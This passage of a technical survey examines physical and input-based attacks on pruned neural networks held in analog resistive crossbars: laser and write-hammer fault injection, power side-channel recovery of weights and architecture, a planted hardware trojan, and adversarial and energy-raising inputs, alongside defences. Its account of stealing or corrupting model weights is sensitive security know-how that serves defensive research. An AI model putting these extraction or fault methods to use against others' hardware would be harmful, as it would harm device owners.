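A laser can heat a few cells far more than a neighbouring tenant could heat a tile. It can also create currents in the silicon beneath the cells. In *Thermal Laser Attack and High Temperature Heating on HfO2-based OxRAM Cells*, Krakovinsky, Bocquet and colleagues (2017) aimed 50-nanosecond pulses at 14 resistive cells in the off state. The resistance of all 14 fell, and five switched on. The standard settings could not switch four of those five back off, but a higher voltage on their access transistors (the switches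 that connect cells to their wires) eventually did.

Heat appears to be the cause, because in their earlier tests infrared and ultraviolet pulses had the same effect, and the metal above the cells absorbed nearly all of the light. In their simulations of those tests, the temperature peaked at about 610 K.

They then heated similar cells, without access transistors, in an oven. At 520 K nothing changed for three hours, after which the average off-state resistance fell from 13 to 4 kilohms. At 570 K all 16 off cells switched on after about 20 minutes. The on cells' resistance also fell, from 500 to 180 ohms, until the two groups were indistinguishable. These temperatures are far above the roughly 350 K reached in *PHANTOM*, so the experiment doesn't show that a co-tenant could switch cells on permanently.

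Krakovinsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker who controlled the laser pulse precisely could lower an off cell's resistance to any chosen value. On an analog accelerator, this would write a new weight. They didn't demonstrate such control, and the cells that switched on often ended up with a lower resistance than normal programming produces.

Experimental results differ on how vulnerable the cells are. *Impact of Laser Attacks on the Switching Behavior of RRAM Devices* (Arumí, Manich and colleagues, 2020) reports no faults from laser pulses in cells in either the on or off state. The tests covered cells of three sizes and used three infrared lasers, with spots 3 to 25 micrometres wide and pulses of up to 3 microseconds. A continuous beam eventually burned out one cell, leaving its resistance well above that of the normal off state. On a crossbar, such damage would remove an unpruned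 weight but have little effect on a pruned one.

In *Evaluation of the Sensitivity of RRAM Cells to Optical Fault Injection Attacks*, Petryk, Dyka and colleagues (2021) changed the state of resistive cells with a laser. Their cells had access transistors, which may matter because Arumí and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the light seems to have acted on the transistors rather than the resistive material. In another experiment, the cells withstood the laser but the surrounding circuits produced errors.

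*Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* describes tests of oxide-based cells with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and repeated reading, in which off cells were far more vulnerable than on cells. These results and those of Krakovinsky and colleagues suggest a risk for pruned crossbars, where an off cell that switches on acts like a stuck-on fault. But the cells in these experiments held single bits and did no neural network calculations.

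Hitting one chosen weight would also be difficult. If there were no access transistors to space the cells out, and cells were 100 nanometres apart in both directions, a laser spot 5 micrometres wide would cover about 2,000 of them. In a network with 75% unstructured sparsity, about 1,500 of these would be pruned. With differential pairs, the damage would come mostly from pairs where only one cell switched on. This could easily happen, because the laser in Krakovinsky and colleagues' test switched on only five of the 14 cells.

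### A simulated laser attack on weights

In *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) modeled both reading and changing weights with a laser, entirely in a circuit simulator. Their crossbar has 256 rows, 128 columns and an access transistor for each cell, and they represent the laser as an extra current injected at a chosen cell. The attacker can measure the column currents but can't see or control the inputs.

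To read a weight, the attacker injects several known currents and records how much the column's output changes. In the simulation, 10 microamperes changed the output by 2.29 microamperes when the cell had a resistance of 5 kilohms, and by 0.68 when it had 20 kilohms. Dividing the injected current by the change in output gives a number that rises with the cell's resistance. Rahman and Burleson fitted the formula

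R = 1.501s − 1.47

where R is the resistance in kilohms and s is that number. For 5 kilohms, s is 10/2.29, or 4.37, and the formula gives about 5.1 kilohms.

The 99.7% accuracy reported by Rahman and Burleson is how closely the formula estimated the resistance of a single cell, not the share of a network's weights that the attack recovered. The error was 0.3% for a 10-kilohm cell with currents in the range used to fit the formula, but 5.75% with larger currents. A real attacker would also have to know how much current the laser produced in each cell. Rahman and Burleson consider it impractical to target individual cells in a large array and propose moving a wider beam across overlapping areas, but the reported estimates come from currents injected into one cell at a time.

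Pruned cells would probably be harder to measure because they have a high resistance, and the simulated output changes shrink as resistance rises. If the formula held for a pruned cell of 300 kilohms, which is far outside the tested range, a 10-microampere injection would change the output by only about 0.05 microamperes. Noise might hide the exact value, but an attacker could still infer from an unusually small change that the weight was pruned, and could use this to map the sparsity pattern.

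For the second attack, Rahman and Burleson simulated a cell whose resistance changes when enough current flows. An injected current of 10 microamperes had little effect, while 1.2 milliamperes raised the resistance from 138 to 336 ohms. Because the weight is stored as conductance, this increase of about 143% in resistance reduces the weight by 59%. The simulation does not establish that a laser could produce such a current in a real array.

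In this simulation, the laser current pushes cells towards the off state, which would weaken surviving weights and leave pruned cells almost unchanged. In Krakovinsky and colleagues' measurements, laser heat turned on cells that were off, which would do the most damage to pruned cells. An attack that works through heat and one that works through current could therefore affect the same pruned network quite differently.

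### Repeated writing

Writing to one resistive cell can disturb others through heat and through the voltage on their shared wires. *NeuroHammer* (Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues, 2021) simulates an attack that uses both effects. The attacker repeatedly writes to a cell in the on state, and the large current heats the cell and its neighbours. Cells in the same row or column also receive half of the write voltage, which is normally too little to change them. A warmed neighbour switches more easily, so its stored bit flips after enough pulses.

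The attack was tested on a simulated five-by-five crossbar without access transistors. It needed fewer pulses when each pulse was longer, the cells were closer together or the surroundings were hotter. The pulses have the polarity that switches cells on, so the cells at risk are those that are initially off, including pruned cells.

Sorrentino and colleagues report that *NeuroHammer* flipped 70% of the targeted bits with fewer than 10,000 accesses, but note that the work did not validate the attack on a physical crossbar. The cell model was also deterministic, so the result does not account for random differences between real cells. In a later simulation of a computer with non-volatile cache and main memory, causing a fault took more than 40,000 writes.

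Joardar and Chakrabarty argue that *NeuroHammer* is impractical because it needs temperatures above 100 °C, but Staudigl and colleagues ran their tests of pulse length and spacing at an ambient temperature of 27 °C. Joardar and Chakrabarty's simulations show that electrical coupling between neighbouring rows has little effect, but they don't test heat spreading between cells, which *NeuroHammer* relies on.

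Their alternative, WriteHammer, needs only the half-voltage that the hardware applies to the other rows during a write, so the victim's cells can be anywhere in the same crossbar. They simulated a crossbar of 128 rows and 128 columns, using a cell model fitted to measurements. They kept writing for 4 milliseconds, which allows about 200,000 writes at 50 million cycles per second.

The effect depended strongly on temperature and on what the victim's cell stored. For a cell with an intermediate resistance, pulses that switch cells off raised the resistance by 0.15% at 25 °C, 6.7% at 75 °C and 30% at 100 °C. At 75 °C, the same pulses raised the resistance of a nearly fully on cell to about 3.5 times its original value but had no noticeable effect on a fully off cell. Pulses that switch cells on showed the reverse pattern.

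Joardar and Chakrabarty point out that an attacker could exploit this when the stored data contains many zeros, as graph data often does. The same reasoning applies to unstructured pruning. If 75% of a crossbar's cells are pruned, one type of pulse could push all of them towards the on state. The two cells in a differential pair would drift together, however, and much of the error would cancel. Structured pruning would leave fewer off cells to attack, but pulses of the opposite type could still weaken the surviving weights.

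WriteHammer requires a crossbar without access transistors and permission to write to the victim's crossbar. The separate tiles in *PHANTOM* would prevent the attack. The attacker also wears out the cell that receives the writes, which Joardar and Chakrabarty accept in order to damage the others.

Malicious software that gained control of programming could wear out a victim's resistive cells by repeatedly rewriting the weights. These cells survive a limited number of writes, and designs such as *Hamun* (2025) aim to extend the life of accelerators that use them. Ferdaus (2022) measured how repeated stress changes the time a resistive cell takes to write, and used the change as a permanent watermark that uses up about 2% of the cells' endurance. This shows that repeated writing leaves a lasting physical trace, but not that an attacker can ruin a neural network with it. Crossbars freed by structured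 pruning could replace worn-out ones if the designer had kept them on the chip.

### Testing a pruned network on a chip

A direct test would run a dense network and its pruned versions on the same analog chip. One version would keep its pruned cells in the crossbar, and another would have whole rows and columns removed. All the networks should have similar accuracy before the attack, and the dense network should receive the same training to tolerate errors as the pruned ones. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy after the attack could come from the training instead of the pruning.

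The researchers would need to read the surviving and pruned cells separately before, during and after heating. Readings during the attack would show whether the off state rises enough to matter, and readings after cooling would distinguish a temporary shift from lasting damage. They would also need to measure the column currents before and after any subtraction, because two errors can cancel in the output. Repeating the test on several chips would show how much the results depend on differences between individual cells.

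A laser comparison should use the same pulse energy, spot size and number of pulses on each network. Researchers should target pruned cells as well as surviving weights, because the laser might switch pruned cells on. They would also have to shield the access transistors and ADCs in some runs to find out which part the laser affects. In a separate test, the attacker could know the weights and choose where to aim.

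The heat experiment could start with a small crossbar, like the 32-by-32 one that supplied the temperature data. That is large enough for part of a pruned layer, and a controlled heater could take the place of the hostile tenant.

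## What power measurements reveal about pruned weights

An attacker may be able to learn enough from a chip's power use to copy its network without disturbing any cells. A region of pruned cells draws less power than a region of surviving weights, which saves energy but may also let an attacker with an oscilloscope tell the two apart.

There is little evidence from real analog hardware. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured a fabricated analog chip, but they recovered a user's images, not the network's weights. The attacks on weights and architecture described below come from calculations and simulations of unpruned networks. The only measurements that involve pruning come from digital processors.

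### Measuring one input at a time

Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, calculated that an attacker can find the sum of a row's conductances from the crossbar's total current. The attacker applies a voltage to that row, grounds the others, and divides the total current by the voltage. With differential pairs, the result is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of that input's weights, but it doesn't reveal their signs. A network that takes digit images of 28 by 28 pixels requires 784 such measurements, one for each pixel.

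In the two-by-two crossbar used earlier, the first row has conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens, so 0.2 volts on that row alone produces 14 microamperes. If a designer prunes the smaller weight and its cell keeps 3.3 microsiemens, the current falls to about 10.7 microamperes. The attacker can calculate that the row's conductances add up to 53.3 microsiemens, but can't tell whether the row holds one large weight or two medium ones.

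These sums are a good guide to which inputs matter. Their correlation with each pixel's average effect on the loss was 0.92 to 0.98 for Merkel's digit networks and 0.87 to 0.91 for CIFAR-10. The average correlations for individual images were much lower, at 0.52 to 0.70 for digits and 0.26 to 0.33 for CIFAR-10.

Merkel used the sums to choose one pixel to alter, which lowered accuracy more than altering a random pixel. Altering several pixels worked less well, because the sums don't show whether to brighten or darken each one. Current measurements also helped an attacker who could see the network's outputs and was training a copy. Images altered using this copy did up to about 20% more damage to the digit network, but for CIFAR-10 most of the differences were not statistically significant.

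Merkel assumed ideal cells and a network with one layer. In a deeper network, the attacker can't switch on a later layer's rows one by one, because the earlier layers determine its inputs. The first layer of an image network is more exposed. If every pixel but one is black, a sliding 3-by-3 filter covers the bright pixel at nine positions, and at each position the pixel drives a different row. The attacker could then read nine row sums from a single image if black pixels correspond to zero volts.

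Pruning makes some of these sums easier to interpret. A row whose weights are all zero stands out because it draws the lowest possible current. Partly pruned rows remain ambiguous unless every weight is −1, 0 or 1, when each nonzero weight adds the same amount and the row's current gives the exact number of them. With offset subtraction, however, a zero weight draws about half of the maximum current, so a row of pruned weights looks like one whose positive and negative weights cancel out.

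### Recovering the architecture

*Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) simulates an attacker who measures the power of each crossbar and its surrounding circuits separately. The attacker knows the hardware design and controls the inputs but knows nothing about the network. The target is a version of LeNet for CIFAR-10, stored on 23 resistive crossbars, each with 128 rows and 128 columns.

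Crossbars that started at the same time belonged to the same layer, and those that ran repeatedly belonged to convolutional layers. The running time of the ADCs gave the number of columns in use. A full crossbar had 128 columns and produced 64 outputs, which its four ADCs converted in 16 rounds. In the first fully connected layer, some crossbars finished after 12 rounds, so each used only 96 columns. Each of the layer's outputs took four columns, two for the sign and two for the precision. Three full crossbars and one partly full one therefore gave (3 × 128 + 96)/4 = 120 outputs, the correct number.

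Wang and colleagues estimated the number of rows from average power. The second convolutional layer had six input channels and 5-by-5 filters, which take 6 × 25 = 150 rows. One crossbar held 128 of these and another held the remaining 22, so the second crossbar used much less power. The estimate didn't have to be exact, because filters are normally square and only a few sizes are plausible. They recovered the whole architecture this way.

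After structured pruning, the same method would give the reduced number of rows and columns in each layer. A thief would learn how far the designer could shrink each layer, which may have taken many rounds of training to determine. Scattered zeros wouldn't affect the running time, because the ADCs convert every column anyway, but they would lower the average power.

Suppose unstructured pruning halved the current of the second crossbar in this example but left the first unchanged. The attacker would estimate 139 rows instead of 150, or about 23 per channel. The nearest square is still 25, so the attacker would infer the correct filter size. The attacker could then compare the expected 22 rows with the apparent 11 and conclude that the second crossbar is only half as dense as the first. Currents also depend on the images, so for this comparison the attacker would need to average the currents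 over many images.

At 500 million samples per second, 1 milliwatt of noise was enough to spoil the column count in fully connected layers, which run only once per image. The filter size was still correct if the attacker could locate the analog part of each cycle. An attacker would also need a very fine electromagnetic probe or direct contact with the power lines of individual crossbars, because measurements of the whole chip would combine the crossbars' signals.

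### Recovering individual weights

The array's total current reveals only row sums, however often the attacker measures it. To separate the weights in a row, the attacker needs a signal from a single column, which the ADCs can provide.

In *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2023) simulated an insider who plants a hidden circuit in the chip. A special image activates the circuit, which diverts the current away from every ADC except one. The attacker then sends an image that switches on a single row, so the remaining ADC converts the current of a single cell. This type of ADC produces pulses at a rate that rises with the current. The attacker finds the pulse frequency in the power measurements and looks it up in a library of reference measurements.

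The target was a three-layer digit classifier on four types of non-volatile memory. With precise enough ADCs, the attack recovered more than 90% of the weights on every type. With less precise ADCs, the share recovered on ferroelectric memory fell to 64.1%. Even so, a copy made using 5-bit ADCs came within 2.65% of the original's accuracy. The attack depends on the planted circuit, and Wu and colleagues expect weights to be harder to recover without it.

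The weights that the attack missed were too small to produce a pulse, and the attacker assumed they had the lowest conductance. This assumption is correct for pruned cells, so magnitude pruning replaces weights that the attack misreads with weights that it guesses correctly. An attacker might therefore copy a pruned network more accurately than a dense one.

Sapui simulated an attack that needs no planted circuit. In correlation power analysis, the attacker sends many known inputs and guesses a weight. They calculate how the power would vary with the inputs if the guess were right, then keep the guess that best matches the measurements. Because the weights stay in the same cells, the attacker can repeat a measurement and average out the noise. If the correct guess has a correlation of ρ with the measured power, the number of measurements needed is about

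N ≈ 25/ρ²

The table gives Sapui's estimates for simulated analog circuits that multiply, add and apply an activation function. The estimates account for noise and the smoothing effect of a chip's power supply.

| Simulated circuit | Correlation | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, resistive memory | 0.24 | 435 |
| One layer, magnetic memory | 0.20 | 625 |
| Three layers, resistive memory: layer 1 | 0.22 | 517 |
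| Three layers, resistive memory: layer 2 | 0.17 | 866 |
| Three layers, resistive memory: layer 3 | 0.12 | 1,737 |

Later layers are harder to read because the activation function compresses large values and all the layers share one power supply. A few hundred measurements would take very little time, but these figures are for small circuits, and Sapui did not extract a complete trained network.

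Pruning could also affect both attacks by letting the designer use less precise ADCs. Sapui's attack needed a median of 360 measurements with 6-bit ADCs and 540 with 10-bit ADCs, so lower precision helped the attacker. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, lower precision hindered the attacker, who had to detect a single cell's tiny current with an ADC built for whole columns.

### Reading the pattern of zeros

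A pruned weight is hard to measure because its cell has little effect on the power. Under Sapui's formula, a cell with a twentieth of another's effect takes about 400 times as many measurements. But a thief can easily use the missing signal to guess that a weight was pruned, as with the simulated laser readings. If the surviving weights show up after several hundred measurements, a position that still shows nothing after several thousand probably holds a zero. The thief may mistake a small surviving weight for a zero, but this usually does little harm to the copy.

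Pruning can also make the remaining weights easier to recover. When the attacker tests one weight in a column, the varying contributions of the other weights act as noise. If a column has n equal nonzero weights with independent inputs and there is no other noise, each weight's contribution has a correlation of 1/√n with the column's signal. The attacker needs about 25n measurements, or 3,200 for a dense column of 128 weights. Pruning 75% of the weights lowers this to 800.

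This advantage shrinks if most of the noise comes from the measuring equipment. An attacker who can switch on a few rows at a time could also get much of the same advantage on a dense network. Structured pruning leaves the remaining columns dense, so each weight would be about as hard to read as before, but there would be fewer weights to read.

The pattern of pruned weights is somewhat useful even without the values of the remaining ones. In the earlier estimate of what a thief has to copy, the positions made up over a third of the information at 90% unstructured sparsity. Someone who knows only the positions could use them as a starting point for training a similar small network. An attacker who wants to cause faults would learn which cells hold surviving weights. The pattern could also help an owner prove theft, since two networks trained independently are unlikely to have the same zeros.

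No analog study described here tested whether an attacker can read this pattern, or compared a pruned network with a dense one.

### Evidence from digital hardware

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. The researchers ran four image classifiers at three sparsity settings and recorded the voltage and current. They then trained a program to recognize the architecture and sparsity setting from these recordings. It identified the architecture correctly 96.5% of the time on average.

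These measurements are evidence that an attacker can recognize a pruned network from its power use. But the attacker only had to choose among a few well-known networks and already knew how the designer might have pruned them. Recognizing an overall level of sparsity is also much easier than finding which weights are zero.

Digital accelerators designed for sparse networks are a closer comparison. Many attacks on ordinary accelerators infer a layer's dimensions from how much data moves to and from memory. In a compressed network, that amount also depends on the number of zeros. *SparseLock* (2023), which proposes a defence for accelerators, notes that these attacks therefore fail on sparse networks. Pruning gave some unintended protection.

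An attack called HuffDuff, published in 2023, removed much of this protection. It uses the time a sparse accelerator saves by skipping zeros. According to *NeuroPlug* (2024), HuffDuff combines timing with a boundary effect, in which a convolutional layer performs fewer multiplications at the edge of an image than in the middle. For example, a filter three pixels wide covers a pixel in the middle of a row at three positions, but a pixel at the end at only two. For a filter five pixels wide, the numbers are five and three. If the hardware skips zeros, moving a single bright pixel towards the edge changes the amount of work, which reveals the filter's size.

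A crossbar that keeps its pruned cells takes the same time whatever its weights are, so the timing part of HuffDuff wouldn't work on it. The current would still vary, and the bright-pixel measurement described above could reveal the filter size without any boundary effect. Timing becomes useful again on analog designs that skip work, such as Dang and colleagues' accelerator, which skips a whole crossbar when all of its inputs are zero. An attacker who can observe the skipping could learn about the crossbar's inputs and, by choosing the network's inputs, might learn about the previous layer's weights.

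HuffDuff also suggests that a defence based on confusing existing attacks may not last. Pruning broke the link between data volume and layer size, but hardware that exploits the resulting zeros made timing depend on them.

### Adding random power

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to hide the power use of a digit classifier on simulated magnetic memory by adding a random load. The circuit's average power use varied with the digit in the image, from 4.60 to 4.68 watts. For each image, they added a random load of between 0.2 and 0.4 watts, which raised power use by about 0.3 watts on average, or 6.5%.

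After this change, the power ranges for different digits overlapped much more. Chowdhury and colleagues did not run an attack, so they did not measure how many more images an attacker would need. Judging by their figures, the protection is probably modest. Without the defence, the standard deviation of the power was about 0.059 watts. Adding a random amount spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4 watts, which has a standard deviation of 0.058 watts, roughly doubles the variance. By the formula above, the attacker would then need about twice as many measurements. An attacker who can send the same image 100 times could reduce the added noise to about 0.006 watts by averaging.

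The extra 6.5% would also cancel half of what pruning saved in the earlier ResNet18 example, where less precise ADCs lowered the accelerator's energy by 13%. A pruned network might need less added noise because its currents already vary less.

Another approach is to make the power constant. Chowdhury and colleagues tested a version that adds power so that every image uses the same total, which removed more than 96% of the variation. But the circuit would need the amount to add for each image in advance, and the pattern of additions repeats, so an attacker might learn it.

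Sapui kept the power more nearly constant by storing the opposite of every bit in a second set of cells, so that the number of cells switched on is always the same. Sapui generated a million measurements of this design in simulations of resistive memory holding an encryption key, and the attack failed. If the same idea were applied to a neural network in differential pairs, each pruned cell would need a partner that is fully on. With an on/off ratio of 20 and the average conductance given earlier for an unpruned image classifier, the cells would draw about 15 times as much current. Pruning would then save no cell current, since every cell and its partner would draw the same total.

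Wang and colleagues suggest measures with less overhead against theft of the architecture. The ADCs could run dummy conversions, so that a partly filled crossbar takes as long as a full one. The crossbars with 96 columns in use would then need 16 rounds instead of 12, a third more. The designer could also store dummy conductances in unused columns to hide differences in power. Both measures use some of the energy that structured pruning saves when it empties part of a crossbar.

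### Rearranging the columns

A designer can also shuffle the columns of a crossbar according to a secret key and restore the order of the outputs digitally. This uses little energy but doesn't protect against Merkel's measurement, because the total current of a row is the sum over its columns, whatever their order. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar limit in simulation. When they swapped blocks of weights within a layer to avoid faulty cells, the variation in power stayed at about 0.059 watts.

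Shuffling gives more protection against a thief who reads the weights column by column. Correlation analysis would still recover what each column computes, but the thief wouldn't know which row of the next layer receives the result. 128 columns have too many possible orders to try them all. The thief might still find the right order by comparing the activity of successive layers or by training the copy to match the original's outputs.

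Pruning could weaken this defence slightly. If unstructured pruning happens to remove every weight in a column, retraining may also leave the matching row of the next layer empty, and the attacker could pair the two. A key that never changes during the device's life also gives the attacker unlimited time. Changing the key would mean rewriting the cells, which uses energy and wears them out.

### Skipping operations at random

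*MACPruning* (2025) uses pruning as a defence for digital devices. Each time the network runs, the device ignores a random selection of the image's pixels and skips the multiplications that use them, rather than removing weights permanently. The network still works because image classifiers tolerate missing pixels. The device always processes the most important pixels to limit the loss of accuracy.

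On a processor that multiplies one number at a time, skipping pixels makes correlation analysis much harder. The device uses the same weight at a different moment in each run, and the running total depends on which earlier pixels it skipped. The number of measurements needed should therefore grow exponentially.

In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) broke the defence on a real microcontroller. The original program wasn't public, so they wrote their own version from its description. They protected the first layer of a small network, which had five neurons, and attacked seven weights in each. Without the defence, 50,000 measurements were enough to recover 34 of the 35 weights. With the defence, the standard attack recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights.

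Casalino and colleagues then noticed that the program takes a different path for important pixels, less important pixels that it processes, and pixels that it skips. Each path leaves a power pattern with its own length and shape. They sorted the measurements by these patterns, cut out the parts that belonged to important pixels and lined them up. The same attack then recovered 24 of the 25 important weights. It also recovered all of the less important weights they targeted, because the chip still leaked information about each weight while processing the next one.

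Casalino and colleagues argue that rewriting the program to avoid the different paths wouldn't solve the problem. An attacker who can tell processed pixels from skipped ones only has to look for pixels that the device never skips. If the device skips each less important pixel half of the time, the chance that it processes a given one in all 20 of 20 runs is about one in a million. The defence therefore reveals which weights are important. They described this second attack but did not test it.

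On a crossbar, the defence would probably be weaker. All the rows work at the same time, so skipping a pixel doesn't change when the others are processed, and there is no running total to disrupt. Setting a row to zero volts half the time would halve the correlation for its weights, so the attacker would need about four times as many measurements. The important rows would always be active, so only the extra noise from the others would protect them.

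Skipping all pixels with the same probability would avoid singling out the important ones, but it would reduce accuracy more. Permanent pruning may make that loss larger, because it can remove the spare weights that help a network stay accurate when pixels are missing.

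## Attacks through manipulated inputs and supplied models

Some attackers send inputs to an analog accelerator or supply the network that its owner programs into it, without opening the device, heating it or measuring its power. Manipulated inputs can cause wrong answers or raise energy use, and a supplied network can hide harmful behaviour that appears only after the owner prunes it.

### Misleading images on simulated crossbars

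An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. The usual method computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. An attacker who has the weights can do this on an ordinary computer. A crossbar computes slightly different sums than the computer does, so an image that the network misclassifies on the computer may still be classified correctly on the crossbar.

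Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated this with unpruned image classifiers on three resistive crossbars. On average, the column currents were 7%, 14% and 26% below their correct values on the three crossbars. The table shows ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the crossbar that had the 26% shortfall. Pixel changes are measured on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

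| Attack | Exact digital hardware | Crossbar, attacker unaware of it | Crossbar, attacker has a matching model of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44% | 88.34% | 88.34% |
| Attacker has the weights, 1 step per pixel | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| Attacker has the weights, 2 steps per pixel | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| Attacker trains copies from the outputs, 4 steps per pixel | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

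The crossbar's errors gave substantial protection when the attacker didn't know about them, but only if the errors were large and the changes to the images were very small. On the crossbar with 7% error, accuracy under the one-step attack was 17.56%, slightly lower than on exact hardware. A digital network whose input images had only 4 bits of precision did as well as the crossbar with the largest errors, at 55.29%, and lost less accuracy on unaltered images.

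An attacker who knew the hardware removed most of the protection. When the attacker trained copies of the network on the crossbar's outputs, the images made with those copies did far more damage than the same kind of attack did on digital hardware. An attacker who had the weights and a matching crossbar model still did slightly less damage than on digital hardware. This remaining protection may be partly an artefact, because the simulated attacker ran the network on the crossbar but calculated the gradients as if the crossbar's multiplications were exact.

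An attacker who models the hardware incorrectly can do worse than one who ignores it. When Roy and colleagues prepared images on the 26% crossbar and sent them to the 7% one, the network's accuracy was 43.45%, compared with 17.56% when the attacker ignored the hardware. Differences between chips could therefore make it harder to reuse one set of images against many devices.

### Measurements on a phase-change chip

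In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues ran a small unpruned ResNet for CIFAR-10 on IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. The chip did the matrix multiplications, and software handled the remaining operations. The network's accuracy in this setup was 84.31% on unaltered images, compared with 88.42% for the original network in software.

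The three attacks on the network used gradients, a random search, and a change to a single pixel. An attack counted as successful only if the network had classified the original image correctly, so that a less accurate network wouldn't look more vulnerable. The original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the same network retrained with simulated noise, a digital accelerator with 4-bit weights, and finally the analog chip.

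Part of the chip's advantage over the original network therefore comes from training and low precision, which can also be used on a digital device. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that training for device errors significantly improves robustness, even when the designer has limited knowledge of which errors will occur. *On the Resiliency of an Analog Memristive Architecture against Adversarial Attacks*, by Paudel, Pentsos and Tragoudas, also reports that an analog design was more resistant than its software version.

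To find out which noise protects the network, Lammie and colleagues simulated the chip with one source of noise at a time, adjusted so that each source reduced accuracy by the same amount. Noise in the column outputs protected the network better than noise in the weights. Noise that stayed fixed after programming protected it as well as noise that changed with each calculation. This matters for security because an attacker with access to the chip can measure fixed noise.

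The study also tested such an attacker on the real chip. The attacker recorded the inputs to every layer and estimated the stored weights from 2,000 multiplications on each crossbar, then used both to calculate gradients. The resulting images fooled the chip more often than images prepared on a model of it, but less often than the same kind of attack fooled the digital accelerator. An attacker might do better by averaging the gradients over many noisy runs, as Sorrentino and colleagues did in their simulated attack on private data.

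These results are more favourable to analog hardware than the simulations by Lv and colleagues, in which an attacker measured a crossbar's errors and used them to make altered images more effective. But the two studies used different attacks and different hardware. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as engineers make analog devices more exact. They also tested RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, but only in simulation because the chip holds about 4.2 million. RoBERTa was again harder to fool on the simulated analog chip than on digital hardware.

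### Pruning and misleading inputs

Studies of pruned networks in software disagree about whether pruning helps against adversarial inputs, as Dangarikar and Merkel summarize. Wang, Ding and colleagues used magnitude pruning and found that heavy pruning made networks much easier to fool, even though accuracy on ordinary images held up. Jordao and Pedrini removed whole structures and found that pruning alone made networks more robust, almost as much as adversarial training does. Guo and colleagues also reported a benefit from sparsity. Other work suggests that moderate pruning helps but that the benefit reverses beyond some critical level.

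The studies' disagreement could come from differences in what they prune, when they prune it or how they train the network. A network with fewer weights may respond less to irrelevant details in an image, which would make it harder to fool. But with too few weights, it may be unable to learn a boundary that keeps a safe distance from the training images.

Dangarikar and Merkel also tested their adversarially trained digit classifiers against such inputs, varying only the sparsity. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, using either one large step or 40 small ones. The table shows average accuracy under attack without faults, with the standard deviation over five runs.

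| Pruning | One-step attack | 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.06% ± 0.92 | 91.17% ± 0.92 |
| 20% | 94.59% ± 1.45 | 92.25% ± 1.52 |
| 40% | 93.90% ± 1.54 | 91.26% ± 1.27 |
| 60% | 95.24% ± 0.82 | 92.32% ± 1.27 |
| 80% | 92.19% ± 0.68 | 89.59% ± 1.28 |

Accuracy stayed above 89% at every pruning level. The 80%-pruned network did slightly worse than the unpruned one under both attacks, which might be the start of a decline at high sparsity. As with faults, a decline could appear sooner on a harder task.

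None of these studies tested a pruned network on analog hardware. The Purdue simulations and the IBM chip used unpruned networks, and Dangarikar and Merkel ran their pruned networks in ordinary software. The analog studies suggest that pruning could have two opposite effects, the first of which is to make attacks easier. In the Purdue simulations, tripling the resistance of fully on cells in a 64×64 crossbar cut the average error from 26% to 7%, and the protection against attacks disappeared. Pruned cells left in place also have high resistance, so they could reduce both the error and the protection in the same way.

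Noise at the column outputs would have the opposite effect. In Lammie and colleagues' chip model, the size of this noise does not depend on the column's conductance, so if pruning halves a column's signal, the noise doubles relative to it. This could protect the network but would also reduce its accuracy. Rescaling the surviving weights to use the full conductance range would undo some of this effect.

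A defence called stochastic activation pruning sets randomly chosen layer outputs to zero each time the network runs, rather than pruning weights. Roy and colleagues included it for comparison. It kept accuracy at 64.26% under the one-step attack when the attacker had the weights but didn't know about the defence, but accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply, to 79.76%.

### Inputs that raise energy use

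A multiplication can be skipped if either the weight or the input is zero. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan, 2020) distinguishes the fixed zeros that pruning leaves among the weights from the dynamic zeros among the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. An attacker who controls the image can reduce the number of zero activations but can't restore a pruned weight.

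Their attack looks for a small change to the image that minimizes

L(x) = −E(x)/k + cC(x)

Here E(x) is a smooth estimate of the number of non-zero activations, k is the number of neurons, and C(x) grows as the network becomes less confident in its original answer. The constant c sets the balance between the two goals. The owner sees the usual answers while the device does more work.

Krithivasan and colleagues tested the attack on four image classifiers in a simulation of Cnvlutin, a digital accelerator that skips zero activations. When the changes had to be too small to notice, the networks ran 1.19 times as long on average. With no limit on the changes, they ran 1.48 times as long, and the product of energy and running time rose by a factor of 1.79, which suggests that energy alone rose by about 20% (1.79/1.48). On a general-purpose processor, which gains less from skipping zeros, running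 time rose by at most 14%.

An attacker doesn't always need access to the network. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) found that nearly uniform images increase the number of non-zero activations about as well as optimized ones. A filter that detects a pattern gives a response close to zero on a blank surface. Batch normalization, the next step in many networks, shifts such values up more often than down, so whole regions become positive. In ResNet-18, 59% of activations were non-zero for ordinary photographs and 71% for nearly uniform images. Müller and Quiring did not measure energy use.

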